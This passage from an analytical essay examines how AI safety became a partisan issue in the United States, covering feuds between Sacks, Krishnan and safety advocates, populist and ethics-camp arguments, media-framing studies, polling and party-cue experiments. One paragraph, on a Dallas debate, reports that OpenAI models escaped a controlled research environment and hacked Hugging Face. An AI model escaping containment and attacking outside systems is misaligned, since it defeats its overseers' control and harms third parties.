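Nolan reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said the same week that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied with the left and were angry about their lost influence. Krishnan accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country."

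People on the other side concede part of this. Ó hÉigeartaigh granted that safety advocates had lobbied and been influential, particularly with the Biden administration. In *The Devil You Know*, the policy writer Anton Leicht faults the movement for "hasty political alignments." He also thinks that safety advocates are perhaps the least left-aligned and most pro-technology of the tech right's adversaries. Any group would lobby the administration in power, so lobbying a Democratic one is weak evidence of a shared ideology.

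Krishnan's better argument is about how safety organizations reach their conclusions. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%, and why organizations such as Open Philanthropy fund most of the people who forecast AI progress. An organization that hires only people who are already alarmed will tend to produce alarming research, even if every researcher is honest. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, he urges these groups to talk to "people in the real world using, selling, adopting AI."

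He also imagined someone in 1997 studying whether Google's search algorithm could help make biological weapons, and concluding that search was a threat to mankind. The most careful version of this view comes from the scholars Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose work Krishnan wants safety groups to engage with. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policy interventions. Mowshowitz replied to the search comparison that almost nobody raised such alarms about search engines, whereas many people have raised them about AI, some of them long before it worked. This shows that AI frightens more people than search did, but doesn't by itself show that AI is more dangerous.

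In November 2025 Sacks named the opposing network the "Doomer Industrial Complex." In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he presents public distrust of AI as the product of a $1 billion campaign by billionaires in the effective altruism movement. Showing that such a network exists would take evidence about grants and jobs, which the name doesn't provide. As rhetoric, the name makes public distrust look like something somebody paid for rather than an objection the industry must answer. Sacks cited as evidence polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But many differences between the two countries other than effective altruists' spending could explain that gap.

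Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a sharper reply. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If the money had bought public opinion, one would expect people to mention extinction more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) did report, however, that safety groups were recruiting content creators to spread warnings about AI by April 2026, though that was too late to explain the distrust Sacks complained about in 2025.

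By August 2026 Sacks had left his White House job and was making a better argument. He said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI," a reference to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses, and that new American models would be held up while China approved its own without delay. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), he says Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute" while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize." This argument doesn't depend on Amodei having a bad motive, because an agency run by entirely sincere people could still leave control of the technology with the government and a few companies.

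Amodei thought that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see every regulation as regulatory capture, that people elsewhere tend to see regulation as a check on corporate power, and that both views are too simple. He said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, added that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is limited because Sacks worries about the approval of each model, and a restaurant doesn't need a new permit for every dish.

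Sacks's focus on safety advocates is odd, because many populists dislike technology far more than Anthropic does. Leicht attributes it to coalition politics: "there are no effective altruists in the GOP." If Sacks showed the same contempt for worries about jobs or children, he would be insulting Republican senators. Leicht acknowledges that old Silicon Valley feuds and real mistakes by the safety movement may also play a part. His theory explains Sacks's choice of target, which a sincere dislike of regulation doesn't explain by itself. Effective altruists may be a convenient target for Sacks even if he believes everything he says about them.

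Party loyalty can also replace the policy argument. When the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm has a stake in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys," Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" without disputing his point about Anthropic.

### The safety camp on its opponents

The safety camp makes much the same accusation against its opponents. Clark writes in his essay that some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. Mowshowitz calls Sacks's post the work of "tech business interests" who stir up partisan hatred to stop reasonable people from cooperating. He says venture capitalists want AI to escape the rules that bind the human workers it is supposed to replace. Ó hÉigeartaigh found it comic to hear about regulatory capture from an administration whose key AI posts,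 he said, were filled with Peter Thiel's business associates and people from Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI.

The officials' investments are on record and need examining. But they don't prove the accusation based on them, because someone who thinks AI will make the world rich will probably invest in it. The belief could as easily have led to the investment as resulted from it. Mowshowitz goes further and says Sacks must have known his statement was false. He infers this from a post and from Sacks's position, which is about as much evidence as Sacks had when he inferred a secret strategy from an essay.

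The camp had answered Sacks's accusation with one of its own, but it reacted more calmly to Krishnan's questions. Mowshowitz disagreed with most of what Krishnan wrote but called it a far better way to engage, and went through his questions one by one. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Sacks's post had irked him, then conceded that parts of the safety movement had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom. Krishnan and Sacks worked in the same White House and wanted much the same policy, so the difference in approach may have affected how the camp responded, though two bloggers' reactions prove little.

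Safety advocates also think about which party their positions are associated with. During the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a stricter California bill, its Silicon Valley opponents portrayed it as the work of "nanny-state Democrats." Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, written from the supporters' side, calls Elon Musk's endorsement the most exciting because nobody could mistake him for a nanny-state Democrat. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a safety advocate lists angles that might interest right-wingers, while insisting that people should work honestly on what they believe in.

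### Populists of the right and left

MAGA populists begin their argument with child safety. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counselor, opposed the moratorium on state AI laws because it would have undone a child protection law Texas had just passed. "I just think it's really important that we don't beta-test on our kids," she told Nicky Woolf for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected to the moratorium on states' rights grounds. These are ordinary conservative arguments that don't depend on predictions about superintelligence.

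The religious argument goes further. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, says many evangelicals believe God made human beings in his image and gave them a place that nothing else should take. Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, accuses AI developers of trying to build "a de facto God," a motive that in this account is worse than greed, and calls the project among the most blasphemous anyone could undertake. Other religious critics are more moderate, including a group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly."

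Allen can also frame the issue for a secular audience. At a debate in Dallas in September 2026, he told a hard-right crowd that data centers were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" who had "already broken out and invaded other companies" (Smith 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). He was presumably referring to an incident two months earlier, when OpenAI models escaped a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Safety researchers would call this a loss of control, but Allen presented it in terms of border security, a subject on which his listeners already had opinions.

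Gage explains that progressive populists, whose main concern is who owns AI, treat surveillance, deepfakes and job losses both as real harms and as a way to draw people toward larger demands about wealth and power. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants to tax large companies' use of AI and expects the subject to be "a decisive issue" in 2028, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*. Because this camp thinks the trouble with AI is that a few rich people control it, it takes for granted that those people will resist rules.

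Some safety advocates hope to use the same public worries differently. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that anxiety about jobs and mass surveillance may be the "gateway" that gets extinction risk onto the agenda. Two camps are therefore appealing to the same voters, one to talk about oligarchs and the other to talk about losing control of AI. Mowshowitz opposes recruiting people with arguments one thinks are false, such as the claim that chatbots use alarming amounts of water.

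The alliance is already a little strained. When Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their data center bill, Sanders talked at length about the risk that AI might kill everyone. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that Ocasio-Cortez also called the threat "existential" but was talking about immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs.

### The ethics camp's complaint

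The AI ethics camp thinks both sides of the Sacks–Clark exchange are talking about the wrong thing. It argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as police arresting innocent people because of facial recognition and underpaid workers cleaning the data that models learn from. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) reports that some ethicists consider this talk merely bad reasoning, while others consider it a "sleight-of-hand trick" that companies use to shift discussion from their products to an imaginary catastrophe.

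The theory that predictions of AI catastrophe are a trick explains why a company might like them, since they make its technology seem impressive. It does not explain as well why people like Yudkowsky make the same predictions and want the companies to stop. The ethicists' other complaint is easier to support, because Arnold and Toner say that many "doomers" do play down present harms as trivial compared with the disasters they fear.

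The tech right has made less of a distinction between existential risk and tech ethics. A venture capitalist's manifesto that was popular in Silicon Valley listed "existential risk," "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" together under the heading "The Enemy."

### One word, several meanings

Gage notes that the safety camp uses "safety" to mean preventing extinction, the ethics camp uses it to mean preventing bias, and MAGA populists use it to mean protecting children, while the tech right sees the word as a cover for regulatory capture. A politician who promises "AI safety" can therefore please three camps that want different bills. Chatbot use by minors, biological weapons and biased hiring software are separate problems, and a ban or test aimed at one does nothing about the others. "Accountability" is also ambiguous, since it can mean testing models or breaking up the companies that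 make them.

Sacks uses "doomer" as an insult. Arnold and Toner use it as shorthand for people with existential fears about AI, and Transformer, which covers safety advocates sympathetically, calls Sanders "a full-blown AI doomer" without apparent malice. Because the word groups people who want to stop frontier AI with people who are building it, anyone who opposes both can use it to criticize them together.

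Hardly anyone in the debate opposes "innovation." Paxton wants Texas to keep regulating lightly so that it doesn't inhibit innovation, but she also says it needs "guardrails." People who call for guardrails all want some kind of rule, but they mean different ones. Paxton mostly means protections for children, while Trahan includes independent tests of leading models. The Guardrails Alliance campaigns against the industry's political money.

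Critics first used "woke AI" to complain about what chatbots say, and later about the companies that make them. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of producing woke AI. Amodei responded by citing a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than those of most major rivals. The label implies that a machine treats one group of people unfairly, which the ethics camp has claimed for years about other groups.

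### Counting the frames

Selected quotations can support almost any theory about the camps, so it helps to count what appears across many articles. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied 7,893 articles published by 69 American news outlets between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an AI model, GPT-4o, to summarize the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories. The researchers also sorted 300 of the harms by hand, and their categories mostly matched the model's. They took each outlet's political leaning from the rating site Media Bias Fact Check. The table shows the share of articles in the left and right groups that mentioned each kind of harm.

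| Harm | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse, such as disinformation or cyberattacks | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Surprisingly, right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination more often than left-wing outlets did. Their examples included Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of color and ChatGPT giving answers skewed against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color and about Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her because of a faulty facial recognition match. The two sides also had opposite fears about misuse. Right-wing outlets feared that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda," while left-wing outlets feared that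 others would use it to "push far-right agenda on social media."

This looks much like group identity, since each side notices the harms to its own people. But the quotations are illustrations, and the researchers didn't count how many articles resembled them. The percentages are also rough, because the right group supplied only 5.8% of the articles, about 460, and the researchers could collect only free pages. The figures don't move steadily from left to right either. Moderately right-leaning outlets mentioned economic and environmental harm more than any other group, at 40.2%.

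Media coverage of extinction risk does not fit Krishnan's account of the left very well. When right-wing outlets covered AI safety, they tended to write about machines that might annihilate humankind, while left-wing outlets wrote more about how easily ChatGPT's protections break.

In Congress, the early language about AI was less partisan than one might expect. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It identifies three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead it. Leach shares the ethics camp's outlook, and sorting passages by theme doesn't show how common each idea was. Still, the senators quoted are all Democrats. Cory Booker said there was no way to put the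 genie back in the bottle, and Richard Blumenthal thought a pause wasn't going to happen, both views that Sacks could have expressed.

Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), a larger study, applied an AI topic model to 28 hearings from that year and instead found "stark differences" in how Republicans and Democrats talked about AI. The two findings are compatible if the parties emphasized different harms but shared the optimism. However, Chamber of Progress represents technology companies, and it also reported that Congress had moved from discussing a new agency toward regulating particular uses, an approach much like the one IBM's witness had asked for at the first of Leach's hearings.

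Neither study separates what politicians say is wrong from what they want done about it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) does this for 5,317 speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments. It codes whether a speaker sees a threat or an opportunity, and separately whether the speaker wants regulation, investment, training or compensation. Two senators who both call AI a threat to jobs may want different bills, one to slow data centers and the other to retrain workers.

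*C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of questions and answers from congressional hearings, starts from the observation that hearings have become places for political performance as much as for gathering information. The majority party also chooses most of the witnesses, so a transcript may reflect whom the party invited more than what it thinks. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) tested this on two subjects. In hearings on abortion, how closely Republicans' arguments matched the witnesses' depended on whether Republicans held the majority, but in hearings on genetically modified food this made no difference. All six of Leach's hearings took place under a Democratic majority, so they can't show which of the two subjects AI resembles. Hearings held since Republicans took over the Senate's committees in January 2025 would make the comparison possible.

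## What polls show about Republican and Democratic voters

On broad questions, Republican and Democratic voters are almost equally worried about AI. They differ more on whether the government has done enough to regulate it, and since 2024 they have swapped positions on whether they trust the government to regulate it well. A voter can answer these questions in any combination. For example, someone who fears AI and wants strict rules may still expect the current administration to write bad ones.

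The size of the party gap depends on what the pollster asks. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026, for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found a 5-point gap on harm, with 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expecting AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative. The gap was 22 points when the survey asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying too little.

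### Worry about AI

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organization. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In November 2021, when Pew described AI a little differently, 37% were more concerned than excited. The share was 38% in December 2022, rose to 52% by the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, it was 52%.

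Overall concern about AI has been flat since 2023, but concern within each party has changed. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats by about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that Republican concern then fell 9 points, to 50% in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. Democratic concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, which left the parties level.

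Trump's return to office, between the last two of those surveys, explains the change among Republicans better than the change among Democrats. Democratic concern rose by 20 points, but 15 of those came before the summer of 2023, while a Democrat was president. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and people's sudden encounter with the technology seems a likelier cause than anything a party leader said.

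Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among adults under 30 rose from 31% in 2021 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, while concern among older people leveled off. Young voters lean Democratic, so some of the apparent rise in concern among Democrats may reflect growing concern among young people looking for their first jobs.

By September 2026, Democratic voters were more worried about AI than Republican voters, but not by much when asked about extinction. A Politico poll, conducted online on September 13–15 by the London firm Public First, which shares its name with the safety camp's super PAC network, asked 2,064 adults how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least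 a moderate risk, as did 60% of Trump voters, even though Trump was dismissing such fears at the time. Among all respondents, 26% called the risk moderate, 20% called it significant and 17% thought the outcome almost certain, for a total of 63%. Some of those who chose "moderate" may have had no firm opinion.

The same poll asked whether AI was already good enough and development should pause, or whether companies should keep building it for its benefits. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters split almost evenly, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing.

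Concern about China may explain part of the difference. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that many voters, especially Trump voters, also want to keep a lead over other countries. Respondents were split over whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. A Trump voter who sees the same danger as a Harris voter, but thinks China would build the dangerous system anyway, has a reason other than party loyalty to oppose a pause. But he may have picked up that belief about China from his party.

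The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28 and also found both disagreement and agreement between the parties. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control. The parties also agreed on protecting workers and promoting innovation. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats put more on the environment. These differences existed long before AI became a political subject.

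### Support for rules

Despite the 22-point partisan gap on regulation in Annenberg's poll, only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said the government had done too much. Most of the Republicans who didn't answer "too little" answered "about the right amount" (31%). The tech right's complaint that AI developers already face too many rules has very little support among voters of either party.

Republicans also did not move toward that complaint during 2026. In Annenberg's survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 53% of Republicans said "too little," compared with 58% in the summer. Each survey included about 500 Republicans, so the rise could be chance, but a large move in the other direction would have shown up.

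Opposition to data centers grew much faster. Annenberg asked whether people would support or oppose new ones in their area. Between winter and summer, opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Republican opposition rose even though Trump was embracing the AI industry throughout those months. Voters are presumably less willing to follow a leader on something that might be built near them.

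Republican and Democratic voters barely differ on preemption. Annenberg asked in the winter whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Among all adults, 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states and 33% weren't sure. The share choosing the states was 15% in both parties, despite the conservative tradition of states' rights.

*AI Toplines* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted on June 10–11 by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, included the middle option of letting states regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law. Half chose it, while 20% would let states set their own rules without that condition and 16% would not let them regulate at all. Supporters of preemption can therefore cite Annenberg's 52% for federal leadership, and opponents can cite the 70% who would let states act at least for now. Both would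 be right, because most people seem to want a federal law but to keep state laws until it passes.

Outside the United States, beliefs about risk seem to matter more than ideology. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, asked how strongly people agreed that "AI requires regulation." Support was higher among people who saw AI as risky and among people who knew more about it, while political ideology and trust in government made no difference. That favors the values-and-beliefs explanation, but only for a very general statement. Libertarians and socialists who agree that AI requires regulation can still disagree about specific bills.

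### Trust in whoever enforces them

In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Pew asked 3,605 adults how much they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China.

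Democrats who trust Brussels more than Washington are not necessarily being tribal. The European Union had passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Trump had just revoked Biden's order, so a Democrat who wanted strict rules could reasonably prefer the government that had some. A Republican who thought European rules were choking off innovation could also reasonably say that they weren't effective.

Testing whether trust follows the party in the White House requires surveys taken under presidents of both parties. Pew asked a similar question in August 2024, under Joe Biden, and in February 2026, under Donald Trump, when it surveyed 5,119 adults. It asked how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), gives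 the share of each party, including independents who lean toward it, with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Trust in the government changed when the presidency changed parties, and it changed more than twice as much among Democrats as among Republicans. Most Republicans still had little confidence in the government under a president of their own party.

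The change is weaker evidence of group identity than it looks, because Trump had replaced Biden. A Democrat whose views had not changed would have had good reason to expect less regulation under Trump. The results for companies are harder to explain this way, since much the same firms were building AI in 2024 and 2026. Overall, 59% of respondents lacked confidence in the companies in both years, but the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12. Some of the industry's leaders had become political allies of Trump in the meantime, so Democrats may have been reacting to what executives did, to their ties to Trump, or to both.

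Reputation scores for individual companies show a similar pattern. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*, a report on a Harris Poll from May 2026, says OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The party gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic had a gap of only 1 point and ranked 15th of 100 well-known companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

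Anthropic had angered the Trump administration earlier that year by refusing to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute may have offset the goodwill Republicans were extending to other AI companies. Alternatively, most people may have had no settled opinion of Anthropic that the dispute could change. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 6% of adults used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT.

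Neither party has convinced the public that it would handle AI better. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. These numbers resemble 1960 polling on racial equality, so if Carmines and Stimson's account of desegregation applies to AI, it is still at an early stage as a party issue.

### Four sets of beliefs about jobs

An older survey suggests that the parties have also switched sides on jobs. In November 2023, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how they thought AI would affect wages, hiring and prices, and whether it would replace workers or make them more useful. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, later published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, used a statistical method called latent class analysis to group people by their whole pattern of answers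 rather than by any single answer or by age, income or party.

The analysis produced four groups, which Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, describes:

- **Complementers** think AI will make workers more capable.
- **Substituters** think it will replace them.
- **Skeptics** doubt that it will have the effects people promise.
- **Uncertains** don't know what to expect.

The boundary between the last two is unclear because the Russell Sage Foundation grant summary *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* says instead that Skeptics lack decisive views.

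Substituters were more likely to favor taxes on automation, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI, while complementers preferred help for workers who have to adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance. The values-and-beliefs explanation predicts this difference, because someone who expects AI to destroy jobs has a reason to want to slow it down. But the study also found that the beliefs divided voters along party lines, so party could have shaped both their beliefs and their policy preferences.

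*Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) found that in the United States, Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic. By 2026 the lean had apparently reversed. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs. In its winter survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried about losing their own job or hours because of AI. Annenberg's questions differ from those in the 2024 paper, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Republicans were also the more worried party in Pew's 2023 data.

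Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reported the study in July 2026 as evidence that voters were already sorting themselves into opposing camps. They may have been, but the data were nearly three years old, and the parties had since changed their positions.

The reversal is hard to reconcile with the view that opinions on AI follow directly from lasting party philosophies, because Republicans and Democrats did not swap their ideas about markets and labor between 2023 and 2026. Magistro plans four more surveys over 18 months, which should show whether beliefs about jobs keep changing and whether support for particular policies changes with them.

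### How wording produces agreement

A June poll by the AI Policy Institute, which wants rules on frontier AI, shows how much voters' answers depend on the options they are given. The institute asked the same voters to choose between three policies, two at a time: no regulation, "guardrails" (mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models), and a temporary ban on building more powerful models.

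| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| No regulation or a ban | 17% no regulation, 63% ban |
| No regulation or guardrails | 8% no regulation, 78% guardrails |
| A ban or guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |

Support for a ban on more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% when guardrails were the alternative. It fell from 56% to 18% among Republicans and from 73% to 26% among Democrats. The overall drop of 42 points is larger than any party gap in this section. It is accurate to report either that most voters would ban more powerful AI or that only a fifth would, but a fair summary is that people like guardrails best and prefer a ban to nothing.

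Other questions in the poll asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. One statement was that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should make sure somebody deals with it. Among Democrats, 87% agreed, as did 82% of Republicans. Many people will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, and this one combines a prediction with a demand and mentions no drawbacks or opposing arguments. Someone who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to look into it can express that wish only by agreeing with the whole statement.

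Wording doesn't account for all of the support, though. The institute also described a bill that would require safety tests before release, and included critics' warning that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. In each party, 72% still supported the bill. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on September 30 by a pollster with no stake in the outcome, found 86% in favor of making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Support might have been lower if the question had mentioned China. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, only 30% chose stopping until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47% chose slowing down. Politico's poll, which didn't offer slowing down as an option, found 48% for a pause.

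Small changes in wording can even reverse a result. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters on April 17–20 in which 38% thought AI helped American competitiveness with other countries and 32% thought it hurt. When Annenberg asked that winter about AI's impact on "U.S. competition with China," 5% expected a positive impact and 43% a negative one. Some people probably thought Annenberg was asking whether the rivalry would get worse.

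The institute's poll also provides slight evidence that a connection with the current administration makes a proposal more attractive to Republicans. When asked about safety tests that the federal government, under Trump, was already carrying out with AI companies, 65% of Republicans supported them, compared with 56% of Democrats. A later question asked people to choose between voluntary and required government review without saying whose idea it was, and 70% of Democrats chose required review, compared with 62% of Republicans. However, the questions differ in other ways, and with about 350 voters from each party, neither gap is large enough to rule out chance.

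The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that respondents thought its survey leaned, if anything, toward AI. This is weak evidence that the questions were fair, because a respondent who hates AI may see a neutral question as favorable to it. GovAI's research review, *What does the public think about AI*, notes that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. The safest comparisons repeat one question in the same words, as Pew does, or put several versions to the same people, as the AI Policy Institute did. The institute's results undercut its own headline, perhaps unintentionally.

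### Why the trend does not prove that voters follow cues

Zaller's theory of party cues fits much of this history. Trump embraced AI, Republicans grew more comfortable with it, and Democrats lost confidence in the companies and in the government. But other processes could have produced the same polling trends.

People may have changed parties rather than their views on AI. Suppose each party has 100 voters, and 50 in each are worried about AI. If ten worried Republicans become Democrats and ten untroubled Democrats become Republicans, 40% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats are now worried, although nobody's opinion of AI has changed. These voters may have switched for reasons unrelated to AI, and since Pew counts independents with the party they lean toward, a small change of mood is enough to move them. But switching could hardly explain a 20-point rise in Democratic distrust of the government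 within 18 months, because an implausible number of people would have had to switch.

Republican and Democratic voters also differ in age, education and work, so a gap in how much they worry about AI may not have a purely political cause. *The Politics of AI*, a paper that uses Gallup surveys of workers, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for education, and once it also accounted for occupation and industry, Republicans were more likely to be frequent users.

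Voters could also influence leaders, as Zaller later conceded. A Democratic politician who saw Pew's figures in 2025 had a reason to become more critical of AI. If politicians did so, voters who had become more critical first would seem to be following them.

Some results fit the cue theory badly. In the Fox poll, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavorably, but independents, who have no party leader to follow, were the most negative group at 64% unfavorable. Republicans turned against local data centers at about the same speed as Democrats. Only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC survey approved of how Trump was handling AI. Pew counts about 46% of adults as Republicans or Republican-leaning, so even if everyone who approved belonged to that group, roughly a third of the group would not have approved.

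Annenberg's tables can't be used to test Zaller's prediction that the partisan split should be widest among people who follow politics closely, because they don't break down answers by party and political attention together. But many opinions aren't settled. Among the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed in both surveys, the correlation between winter and summer answers was 0.64 on AI's expected impact and 0.55 on data centers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Voters whose opinions change this much could be easy for a leader to persuade, or they could be responding to that week's news. Researchers would have to randomly assign who hears a leader's position to find out whether it changes voters' opinions.

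## Controlled studies of party labels, arguments and debate

Experiments avoid some of the problems with polling trends. If researchers randomly choose which respondents learn that Trump supports a bill, the two groups should otherwise be similar, so any difference in their answers that is too big to be luck must come from what they heard.

### Following the party

The classic experiment on party labels is one of four studies of the subject in Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003). Liberal and conservative students read about a welfare program that was either generous or harsh. Without a party label, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives the harsh one. When the description said that Democrats or Republicans in Congress supported the program, students mostly sided with their own party whatever the program contained, with liberals backing even a harsh program if Democrats did.

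The students denied that their party had influenced them, but they thought party loyalty influenced other people, especially their ideological opponents. People in AI politics talk about one another in much the same way.

Cohen's fourth study makes the result less damning because it found that the party label changed what participants assumed about the policy's facts and moral meaning. A liberal may have inferred that a harsh program must have some hidden merit if Democrats supported it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand identified this possibility as a weakness of such experiments.

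Party and ideology usually align, so a Republican who agrees with a Republican leader may be loyal or may simply be conservative. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) separated the two by using Trump, who had made statements both for and against a range of controversial policies, according to BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?*. The researchers could tell some respondents that he supported the liberal position on an issue, others that he supported the conservative one, and a third group nothing about him.

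The liberal cue helps distinguish loyal Republicans from conservative ones. Both would agree with Trump when he takes a conservative position, but only the loyal ones should follow him to a liberal one. Many did follow him. Republicans, including those who called themselves conservatives, became more likely to support a liberal policy when they heard that Trump supported it. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to do so. Outside a survey, though, people who know little about politics are also the least likely to hear what Trump thinks about a bill. This design also can't separate loyalty to Trump from trust in his judgment.

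Later experiments suggest that party labels matter less when people have other information. Most people come across a party's position in a news story, among other details. In an experiment summarized by PoliSciData, 12,177 Americans were shown versions of 70 real news articles with the party cues left in or taken out. The cues had mostly modest effects, smaller than in many earlier experiments with artificial or simplified cues. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes research in which Ryan McKay and a colleague found that clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow party cues, while encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect. The second result fits Kahan's doubts about careful thinking. A plain summary of an AI bill might therefore reduce the influence of party cues more than an appeal to keep an open mind.

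Party labels usually still matter when people have policy details. In a 2009 experiment with 4,019 American adults about military intervention in South Korea, describing both parties as supporting intervention rather than opposing it raised respondents' own support by 12% to 22%. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties changed their support by 5% to 12%.

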